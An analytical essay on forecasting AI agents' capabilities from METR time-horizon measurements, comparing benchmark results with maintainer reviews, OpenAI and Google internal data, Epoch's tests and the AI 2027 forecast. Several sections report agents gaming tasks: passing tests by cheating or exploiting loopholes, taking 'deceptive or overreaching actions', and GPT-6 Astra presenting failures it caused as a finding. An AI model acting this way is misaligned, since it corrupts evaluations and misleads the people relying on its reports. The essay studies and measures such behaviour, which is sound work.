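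If the trends run parallel, the 99% horizon follows the 50% horizon after a fixed delay. On the three curves, GPT-5's 99% horizon is 6.1, 8.1 or 9.2 doublings short of its 50% horizon of 137 minutes. At 131 days per doubling, the best models would reach 99% reliability on tasks of that length between October 2027 and November 2028, or later if their success curves are really getting flatter.

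## Work that no automated test can grade

METR has twice had people review agents' code that had passed automated tests, and both times they turned much of it down.

### Code that passes and code that a project accepts

In its first comparison, in 2025, METR tested one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The programmers' own solutions to these tasks changed more than 500 lines on average. METR's staff reviewed four of the model's changes that had passed the tests and found none acceptable as it stood.

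METR (2026) followed this up in March with a larger study, this time using four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Two came from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 solutions to these issues from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these solutions, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged into their code, and did not tell the maintainers which were which.

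On average, 56% of the models' solutions passed the tests, but the maintainers would have merged only about 21%. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, all of which their own projects had previously merged. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. This reduces the average gap between the test pass rate and the merge rate from 35 percentage points to 24. METR's main finding, that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes, already includes this adjustment. Without it, the maintainers accepted slightly under 40% of those changes.

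The unadjusted figure is the better guide to how often a maintainer would merge an agent's first attempt, while the adjusted figure is better for comparing agents with people. That comparison is still uneven, because the human changes were finished versions and each agent had a single attempt, with no chance to revise after a reviewer's comments as most developers do. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human changes. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

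Some rejected changes did not fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases in which its passing code failed to solve the problem. They accepted Claude Opus 4's changes hardly more often than 3.7's, though many of its failures were now only matters of quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in that respect.

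METR doesn't consider the gap a fundamental limit, since better prompts and a chance for the AI to respond to comments would probably fix many of the quality problems. That seems right for style, but less so for changes that pass the tests without fixing the issue. The gap also makes an earlier METR result slightly less surprising. In early 2025, open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models could already solve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

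Rejections at this rate can shorten a horizon drastically. Suppose reviewers accept a fixed share s of the work that passes. For half of all attempts to be acceptable, a share 0.5/s must pass the tests, and an agent passes that often only on shorter tasks. The table applies this to the curve for GPT-5 from August 2025:

| Share of passing work that reviewers accept | GPT-5's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
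| 100% | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 73 minutes |
| 70% | 45 minutes |
| 60% | 19 minutes |
| 55% | 8 minutes |
| 50% or less | None |

In the last row, even an agent that passed every test would produce acceptable work at most half the time.

These are illustrations, because nobody has measured the share on METR's suite, and it probably varies by task. For example, when the answer is a single file name, a reviewer has little style to object to. The 2025 comparison weakly suggests that large changes do worse than the small ones in SWE-bench Verified, which average about 17 lines. But even if maintainers accept four in ten, a sample of four would contain no acceptable change 13% of the time.

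### Passing the test by cheating

An agent can also pass by exploiting a loophole or breaking the rules of the task. METR searches its runs for such cases with language models, with keywords and by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide which to rescore. When METR tested GPT-5, an AI reviewer that read the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR normally counts runs that involve cheating as failures, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

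In June 2026, the rule for scoring cheating largely determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had run in its standard scaffold. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that Sol's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. The two differ by a factor of 24, or 4.6 doublings, which is about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. With cheating counted as failure, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and with cheating counted as success, it was more than a year and a half ahead.

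The effect is so large probably because strong models cheat mostly on the hard tasks they would otherwise fail. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents faced with hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to. Counting cheating as success therefore removes the few failures that would lower the estimate.

Neither figure shows what Sol could do without cheating. The 11.3-hour figure is too low if Sol cheated on some tasks it could have solved anyway, and too high if reviewers missed some of the cheating. The 270-hour figure is barely a measurement, because it is far above METR's 16-hour limit and credits the agent with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating runs would also overstate the model's ability if most of them were on tasks it couldn't otherwise solve. The 11.3-hour figure is more useful to someone who wants to delegate work,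 but a reader who sees only that figure wouldn't know how much it depends on METR's ability to catch cheating.

### Other fields, with other horizons

METR's suite consists of software work partly because programs can score it. In July 2025, METR estimated horizons from nine benchmarks in a wider range of fields, including competition mathematics, operating a computer by sight and self-driving cars. The doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months, with a median of about four months and self-driving at the slow end. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 2.5 months grows almost 800-fold, compared with 64-fold if it doubles every four months and less than threefold if it doubles every 17 months.

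The estimates are rougher than those from METR's own suite, because many benchmarks don't record how long each task takes a person. The fast growth in several unrelated fields is still useful evidence, since the quirks of METR's software tasks are unlikely to reappear in mathematics contests.

The 40- to 100-fold gap between visual computer use and software is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, and the two horizons were growing at a similar rate. If both double every four months, agents that operate a computer by sight would reach any given task length 21 to 27 months after agents that write code. Someone who knows the gap and the doubling time can turn a software forecast into one for another field, as long as the two trends stay parallel. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

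Task length hardly affects success in some domains, such as understanding videos, so the success curve is nearly flat and the point where it crosses 50% means very little. A question about an hour-long video may concern a single scene, which makes it about as easy as a question about a short clip. If the steepness b in METR's equation is only 0.05, raising a from 0.2 to 0.4 moves the horizon from 16 minutes to 256, although the model's success rate rises by only about five percentage points at each length.

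The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, publishes a separate estimate for cybersecurity. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, puts the doubling time for cyber tasks at roughly eight months. At that rate, task length would grow eightfold in two years, compared with a hundredfold at the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's harder suite in November 2026. But the two figures cover different periods, and METR's own suite includes cybersecurity tasks, so it would be unsafe to conclude that cyber abilities are growing more slowly than other software skills.

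### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

Contest problems have right answers, and an observer can tell whether a car needed its driver to step in. Much research is harder to grade, because a team may not learn for months whether it chose a good direction, and experts may disagree even then. This affects training as well as testing. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in code and mathematics, where a program can check each attempt, but Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. This is a reason to expect AI to be worse at such work, and perhaps to improve at it more slowly.

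METR's capability update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes judgement tasks of this kind, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of *MIT Technology Review*, models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Yet METR's staff did not consider any of the AI designs useful, so a design can evidently score just above the bar without being one that METR would want to use.

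A June evaluation by METR (2026) suggests a likely reason. METR gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which solved some that no public model had solved before. But the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on a separate open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Designing an evaluation consists largely of such choices, so a model could write flawless code for a test that measures the wrong thing.

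Still, the absence of useful designs is hard to interpret without knowing how many human designs the same staff would have found useful. METR has been designing evaluations for years and has probably already had many of the obvious ideas. The maintainers in the March study rejected nearly a third of the human changes that their projects had merged. If METR had reported only the maintainers' verdicts on AI code, the agents would have looked worse than they were.

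In the other judgement task, models score philosophical arguments, and they did this less well than people. The task closely resembles LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset from Redwood Research that METR (2026) had used in September to test Opus 5.5. Epoch AI describes LMCA as 560 texts that take a position in fields such as decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rate how good each argument is, which they can do even when nobody knows whether the position is correct. A model rates the same arguments, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts', where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

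There are only 2,140 expert ratings, so more than half of the arguments have just one, and one expert's opinion is a noisy standard. If two experts' ratings correlated at 0.5, a model that perfectly predicted the average opinion of all experts would still correlate at only about 0.71 with any one expert's ratings. The fair comparison is with how well another expert would do, so "fell short of human performance" is more informative than the raw score. Neither can be turned into a time horizon, because a correlation has no pass mark and there are no human working times for the arguments.

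A stricter test of judgement is to let an agent do a whole piece of research. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, a virtual machine with graphics chips and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

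Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures to weaknesses including a poor sense of what is publishable, trouble abandoning an approach that wasn't working, and uncreative responses to flaws in the research design. Two papers is a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may be unsympathetic to a different approach. But the agents also drifted from their instructions and kept poor track of their resources, and those faults don't depend on the raters' taste.

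### One trend with a delay, or two trends

METR's *Progress Report* from June 2026 also reports that agents can complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but are significantly weaker at work that needs strategic judgement. Forecasters need to know whether judgement will follow the same trend as tested work after a delay, or is a separate ability with its own trend.

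The difference is easy to state with METR's success curve. For work that an expert must accept, replace a, which reflects the agent's ability on tested work, with J:

log(p/(1 − p)) = J − b·log2(t)

If judgement (J) lags a by a fixed amount c, the expert-accepted horizon is the tested horizon divided by 2^(c/b), where b is the increase in a that doubles the tested horizon, and both horizons double at the same rate. The same is true if reviewers accept a fixed share, above 50%, of the work that passes the tests, though the divisor is different. If they accept 60%, GPT-5's expert-accepted horizon is about a seventh of its tested horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, expert-accepted work would then reach each task length about ten months after tested work. But if J rises only half as fast as a, the expert-accepted horizon takes twice as long to double, and METR's trend can't be used to forecast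 it.

Several results fit a fixed discount, meaning that AI lags on this work but improves at the same rate as on other work. Kwa and colleagues found that success on messier tasks rose about as fast as on tidier ones, though a program scored both. The tasks AI could complete were far shorter in visual computer use than in software, but their length was not growing more slowly. The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" METR's bar within a year also shows that judgement is improving, but not how fast, because the labels are only ranked and nobody knows how many doublings separate them.

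METR considers the SWE-bench study's evidence for separate trends weak. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5), but the difference falls to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when the comparison includes only models that were the best at their release. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

Even a solid difference of this size would not rule out a fixed discount, because a fixed discount also widens the gap in percentage points when scores rise. Suppose the adjusted merge rate is always 55% of the test score. The share of the 95 issues that passed the tests rose from 32% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap would then grow from 14 points to 30 in about 15 months, or roughly 12 points a year, which is slightly more than METR observed.

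The better argument for separate trends is that AI companies can apply more reinforcement learning to tasks that a program can score, so the gap in performance between those tasks and others may widen with each new model. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because Mythos did well on a contest to train a small language model quickly, where the result is easy to measure. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain. Naam also argues that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is growing, based on data about how OpenAI and Google use AI internally.

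There is too little evidence to choose. A forecaster could reasonably use the fixed discount for code that maintainers must accept, where many complaints concern style and agents have already improved. Forecasters don't yet have a discount for choosing research questions or designing evaluations, because nobody has published a horizon for such work.

To test which reading is right, researchers would need tasks of many lengths that experts grade by judgement, and records of how long people took to do them well. They could then fit a success curve to the experts' grades and compare its horizon with the one from automated tests. If the ratio between the two horizons stayed the same from one generation of models to the next, the discount would be fixed. The experts would have to grade work by people, old models and new models mixed together and unlabelled, because standards can change. METR warns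 that open-source maintainers' expectations may change as agents write and review more code.

The measurements would also have to cover a long period. Suppose the tested horizon doubles every four months and the expert-accepted horizon every eight. After one year, the ratio between them would have grown by a factor of 2.8, which is easy to miss when the confidence interval for a single model can span a factor of 12. After two years, it would have grown by a factor of 8. Researchers could avoid the wait by running models from 2024 on the new tasks now, but the oldest might fail every task, which would show only that their horizons were very short. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

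## What OpenAI and Google recorded on their own staff's tasks

OpenAI's researchers give coding agents whatever work needs doing, and the company records how often the agents finish it without help. It published its latest figures on 18 November 2026 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October, agents finished 46% of the tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

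Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

METR's results would suggest much higher rates. If the working-week horizon reported in November is at 50% reliability and the success curve is as steep as GPT-5's, the best models would complete about 90% of three-hour tasks. Three days after OpenAI's report, Naam argued that charts like METR's are "badly misleading" about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. He calculated that, at 80% reliability, horizons derived from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

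### How OpenAI counted a success

OpenAI had explained its basic method in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The data cover most of its research organisation's sessions with coding agents. "Researcher" includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A classifier, itself an AI agent, looked for evidence of each task's outcome and decided whether the task had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome, and its chart over time omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method for the November comparison, so some of these details may have changed.

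The task lengths are estimates of how long the work would take a person, and nobody timed a person doing it. Fortune (2026) mistook these estimates for the agents' running time when it covered the September report, writing of tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours".

The rule for success also differs between the two reports. In September, OpenAI counted a task as successful even if a person had intervened, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. The November rates cover only tasks that agents finished alone, so reading the September and November rates as one series would mix two success criteria.

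OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It gave no success rate for such tasks, and the intern works under human direction. The announcement could therefore be true even if agents finish only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own.

### Where the ratios come from

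Naam also compares the internal figures with the 26.7-hour horizon that forecasters inferred from the ECI for the best models as of 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's 80% horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes. The lower ratios of 33 and 41 are "model-matched", meaning that they use the inferred horizon of a comparable model instead of the best one available. If the internal horizons are the same in both comparisons, the numbers fit together like this:

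| 80% horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| On the company's own tasks | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Inferred for a matched model | 6.6 hours (33 times) | 6.2 hours (41 times) |
| Inferred for the best models on 1 September | 26.7 hours (133 times) | 26.7 hours (177 times) |

Naam's ratios for *AI 2027*, a scenario that projected very fast progress, are 111 and 114. The matched ratios are the fairest test of METR's measure, because the ratios of 133 and 177 also include the difference between the models staff used and the best models anywhere.

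Google's figure comes from the model card that Google DeepMind issues with Gemini 4 Argon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is similarly cautious and finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Google is automating some parts of the work, but people remain involved. A nine-minute horizon would fit that finding, but so would a much longer one, because research also depends on computing power and people's decisions about what to try.

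OpenAI's 80% horizon of 12 minutes is far below the two-to-four-hour band, and small differences in the data can change it a lot. A logistic curve through the two October success rates, each placed at the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale, gives 16 minutes. If agents had finished 45% of the two-to-four-hour tasks instead of 46%, the same calculation would give 12. The 50% horizon would change much less in proportion, from 133 minutes to 122. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would be a much better basis for the 80% horizon than a curve drawn from longer tasks.

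One objection to Naam's argument is that the benchmark horizons are inferred, not measured. This is a good objection to the 26.7-hour figure, which is hard to reconcile with METR's own results. It is a weak objection to the 6.6-hour figure, because a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and GPT-5's ratio between the two horizons would have an 80% horizon of about seven hours.

The ECI may also be the wrong index to convert. GPT-6 Astra's overall score is two points above its software score, partly because of its 170 in mathematics, which Jaeho Lee reports. If Astra is the matched model, converting from the software score instead might shorten its inferred horizon by about a quarter and reduce the ratio from 33 to 24, which is still a very large gap.

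### The same data at 50% reliability

OpenAI's success curve is flatter than the ones METR fits to its own tasks. On the curve through OpenAI's October rates, the 50% horizon is eight times the 80% horizon, compared with 5.5 times on METR's curve for GPT-5. OpenAI's horizon therefore compares less favorably with METR's at 80% than at 50%.

At 50% reliability, the two horizons are 40 hours and 133 minutes, which differ by a factor of 18. That is a little over half of Naam's factor of 33. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, agents would need 15 months to close an 18-fold gap and 18 months to close a 33-fold one. The choice of reliability therefore doesn't explain why agents do so much worse on OpenAI's tasks.

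It matters far more for the claim that the gap is growing. Naam says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew "dramatically more slowly" from June to October than forecasts predicted. Curves through the March and October success rates show slow growth too, but only at 80%:

| OpenAI's internal horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

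If METR's horizons doubled every 3.6 months over the same period, the gap would have nearly tripled at 80% and grown by about half at 50%. Agents became much more likely to finish long tasks, but the fitted curve became flatter, which held down the 80% horizon. With only two bands, we can't tell whether agents really stopped improving at short tasks.

### Impossible tasks and unnecessary help

METR tries to remove tasks that nobody could complete, but researchers can't do that with their own work. They ask for things that turn out to be impossible, lose interest halfway, or change their minds about what they want. OpenAI may have excluded some of these cases as uncertain, but any that its classifier marked as failures would lower the success rate even for a perfect agent.

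Human interventions can do the same. METR's agents work alone, so nobody can interrupt them. A researcher at OpenAI might correct an agent that was about to fail, and that task should count as a failure. But the researcher might also step in too early or add a new request. If every intervention counts as a failure, some of the failures are weak evidence of what the agent can do.

Suppose a fixed share u of tasks, whatever their length, can never count as a success for reasons like these. The recorded success rate is then

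recorded rate = (1 − u)·p(t)

where p(t) is the agent's success rate on the remaining tasks. Refitting the October curve for different values of u gives these horizons. The last two columns compare them with a benchmark horizon of 40 hours at 50% and 6.6 hours at 80%.

| Share of tasks that can't succeed | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gap at 50% | Gap at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes | 18 times | 24 times |
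| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes | 13 times | 15 times |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes | 10 times | 9 times |

With a share of 20%, the curve for the remaining tasks is almost exactly as steep as GPT-5's. At that share, the 50% horizon would have doubled every 3.9 months between March and October, close to METR's pace, and the 80% horizon would have doubled every six months instead of every 19 months. Naam's claim that growth is slow is therefore much less secure than his claim that there is a gap.

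The true share is unknown, and 20% may well be too high. It can't exceed 21% for monitoring training runs, since agents succeeded at 79% of those tasks. Mistakes by the classifier would also flatten the curve. If it misjudged one in ten successes and one in ten failures, it would record a true success rate of 80% as 74%.

The effect of counting interventions as failures could be even larger. If more than half of October's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved some help, as in OpenAI's earlier data, agents and researchers together would have completed over 70% of tasks of that length. The share that needed help has probably fallen as agents improved, so this figure is more of an upper limit than an estimate. It also can't be compared directly with METR's horizons, because METR's agents get no help.

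Requiring AI to succeed without any help is probably too strict a test of how much it speeds up research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of people and AI working together. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study covered only one task, whose result is easy to measure, but a count of tasks that agents finished alone would miss this kind of gain.

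OpenAI's researchers also seem to value agents that often need help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cites a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, and researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgement. But respondents would be unlikely to give up that many colleagues if the agents were reliable only on 12-minute tasks and useless on longer ones.

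### Whose hours they are

The largest correction may come from differences in whose time is counted. METR's task lengths are based on the time someone new to the task would take, but OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take, which could mean the researcher whose project it is.

In METR's small comparison, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If OpenAI's estimates describe insiders and the same ratio applies, a 12-minute task at OpenAI corresponds to one to four hours in METR's terms, and Naam's factor of 33 would shrink to about 2 to 7. A ratio near 5 is probably the better guide, because the ratio was smallest on the longest issue.

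Other errors would make the true gap larger than Naam's. METR's agents must attempt every task in the suite, but researchers can do the work themselves when they don't trust an agent with it, so the tasks they delegate are probably easier for AI than their work as a whole. Excluding uncertain outcomes probably favours agents too, since success is easiest to confirm on clearly defined work. The classifier might also accept results that an expert would reject, as automated tests do.

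There is good evidence that agents do worse on real research tasks than METR's headline figure implies, but the figure of 33 is not a reliable measure of the gap. If a fifth of the tasks could never count as successes and the estimates were for insiders, most of the gap would disappear. If neither is true and researchers delegate mainly the easy work, the gap is larger than 33. OpenAI could narrow this range considerably by timing outside engineers on a sample of the delegated tasks and publishing how many failures involved impossible requests or unnecessary interventions.

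### Harder requests, and Anthropic's missing data

Critics of Naam could also argue that agents' success rates understate progress because people give better models harder work. People do give them longer work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold between the start and middle of 2026.

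OpenAI compares tasks of the same estimated length, so longer requests alone don't distort the comparison. The rates would understate progress only if tasks of the same length had become harder, and the mix of tasks could equally have become easier. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, and OpenAI reported that their use for this work grew notably between January and August.

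The effect could be large. If all the tasks in a band consisted of writing inference and serving code, with a success rate of 25%, and researchers replaced 39% of them with monitoring tasks, the rate would rise to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A change that extreme is unlikely, and the example doesn't account for the two kinds of work possibly differing in length. But this increase is nearly as large as the whole recorded rise from 23% to 46%, which is why OpenAI warns that its figures don't isolate changes in capability. To remove the effect, OpenAI could run its March and October models on the same set of past requests.

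Naam's essay has no comparable figures for Anthropic, which may have the best agents for this kind of work. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the figure weights each task by how long it would take a person. It is a share of the company's work, not a success rate, so it can't be used to derive a horizon. Claude itself produced some of the ratings.

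Naam addresses three of the objections in an addendum: that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some tasks are impossible. He still concludes that the charts are wrong. He thinks the gap exists mainly because benchmark builders need tasks a program can score, and so leave out much of the mess of real work. He credits METR with trying to fix this and cites the update by Kinniment and colleagues as part of that effort.

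Naam says Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls it irresponsible for the company to have made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its assessment. He wants AI companies to compete over who publishes the most. He has a good case for disclosure, but without the data it is unclear whether Anthropic's agents have the same gap, so for now his ratios apply only to OpenAI and Google.

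### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI instead tested whether models' work on its staff's tasks was good enough to use. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that the organisation does regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. For each task, a rubric lists what Epoch would expect of an employee's work. In October, the best two of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

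Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. If success means "good enough to accept", the success rate is zero, so there is no 50% horizon at any task length Epoch tested. A headline that AI does 65% of Epoch's work would be badly wrong, because the missing 35% may include the hardest parts and someone still has to find and fix the mistakes.

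One of GPT-6 Astra's errors shows how serious this can be. When asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who checked only that the code ran and the report was complete could easily have missed the error. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work, which is consistent with METR's findings on judgement tasks.

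In November, Epoch repeated the test with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two in the title, which lead the ECI. This is further evidence that high benchmark scores don't guarantee usable work, and it avoids one weakness in Naam's comparison because nobody had to infer a horizon.

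However, the result probably understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the collection because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models master them, models will keep failing all the tasks that remain, no matter how many of the original ones they can do. Keeping the mastered tasks in the count would let Epoch report what share of its regular work AI can do to an employee's standard, and how fast that share is growing.

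## AI 2027 and the step from a trend to a date

To turn a trend in time horizons into a date for automated programming, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon would be enough. The best-known attempt underlies a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might take over the coding at a leading AI company by early 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. The group later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

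The dates in AI 2027 come from a companion forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best engineer. An AI can meet this definition even if people still choose which experiments to run.

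### What went into the 2025 forecast

One of the forecast's two methods extends METR's trend. These were its main inputs:

| Input | Median assumption |
|---|---|
| Starting 80% horizon (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 15 minutes |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months |
| Horizon needed on METR's tasks | 10 years (Lifland), 1.5 months (Jurkovic) |
| Making the AI cheap and fast enough | 4 months more |
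| Companies' lead with unreleased models | 1.2 months less |

The forecast date depends on the reliability required. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, and starting from that figure would have made the date nine months earlier by removing two doublings. Requiring 99% reliability would have made it about 20 months later if Ord's constant-hazard formula held.

Lifland's required horizon of ten years allows for the gap between benchmarks and real work. He thought six months would be enough if the tasks were a company's real work and their lengths were based on how long the best engineers take. METR's tasks are tidier and its contractors slower, so he multiplied by 20, which adds 19 months to the forecast if the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. His 80% confidence interval for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years.

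At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's task length of 1.5 months is ten doublings away and Lifland's ten years is just over 16. With a constant doubling time, AI would reach them in December 2028 and April 2031, before the small adjustments for cost and unreleased models. But both forecasters' simulations gave a median of 2027. Most of the difference comes from two further assumptions, that AI would speed up the research that improves AI and that the doublings might get shorter even without such help.

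Lifland and Jurkovic modelled the help from AI as a multiplier on the pace of progress that rises gradually until the superhuman coder arrives. In December 2025 they disclosed a bug in how the code calculated this rise. For a multiplier rising from 1.1 to 8.5, the value at the halfway point should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. The bug made the median about nine months too early.

### When each doubling takes less time than the last

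Growth is superexponential if the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Lifland gave this a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%, and in those simulations each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that 3.65, and so on. The time for n doublings, starting with one of length D, is

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D·(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10D. If D is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028.

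| 80% horizon | Time with a constant doubling time | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 22.5 months | 18 months |
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 134,000 years | 135 months | 43 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

On this curve, the required horizon has little effect on the forecast date. The two ends of Lifland's interval, one month and 1,200 years, are reached 62 months apart if the doubling time is constant, but only 13 months apart if it shrinks. The starting horizon also has little effect. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, and the first doubling took the same time, the curve would reach a ten-year horizon less than four months later.

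METR's measurements are also a poor early test of whether the doubling time is shrinking. After one year, the horizon would be 95 minutes if the doubling time were constant and 115 minutes if it were shrinking. That difference is much smaller than METR's confidence intervals, but the two curves reach a ten-year horizon three years apart. Most of the disagreement about the date therefore comes from an assumption that the first year of new data can't settle.

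Lifland and Jurkovic had three reasons for assuming that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. A person who can manage a one-month project probably needs little extra skill to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may take more. METR's trend had also been faster since 2024. Finally, an AI that matched people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which growth with a constant doubling time would never reach.

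The last argument shows only that the curve must bend at some point if AI is to match people completely, not that it has begun to bend or that 10% is the right rate. The 10% curve fits the past poorly when run backwards from early 2025. It puts GPT-2's two-second horizon about eight years before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the real interval was six. A similar hyperbolic curve that Kwa and colleagues tried also fitted poorly.

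### titotal's criticism and the replies

In June 2025, a forum author writing as titotal examined the forecast's code and assumptions at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* and found the modelling unjustified in many places. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response from someone who had also explored the code, says much of the critique concerns the superexponential curve. The respondent had already set that curve's probability to about zero because it looked suspicious.

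titotal also objected to the forecast's other method, which starts from the date when AI saturates RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, but they had to guess the maximum score at which it would level off. titotal showed, too, that their saturation dates were inconsistent with the growth in horizons that they assumed elsewhere.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that guessing a maximum was better than fitting nothing. They liked the analysis of the inconsistency and considered dropping RE-Bench from the model. They conceded that a graph they had shared on Twitter didn't represent a typical run of the model, withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But they still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

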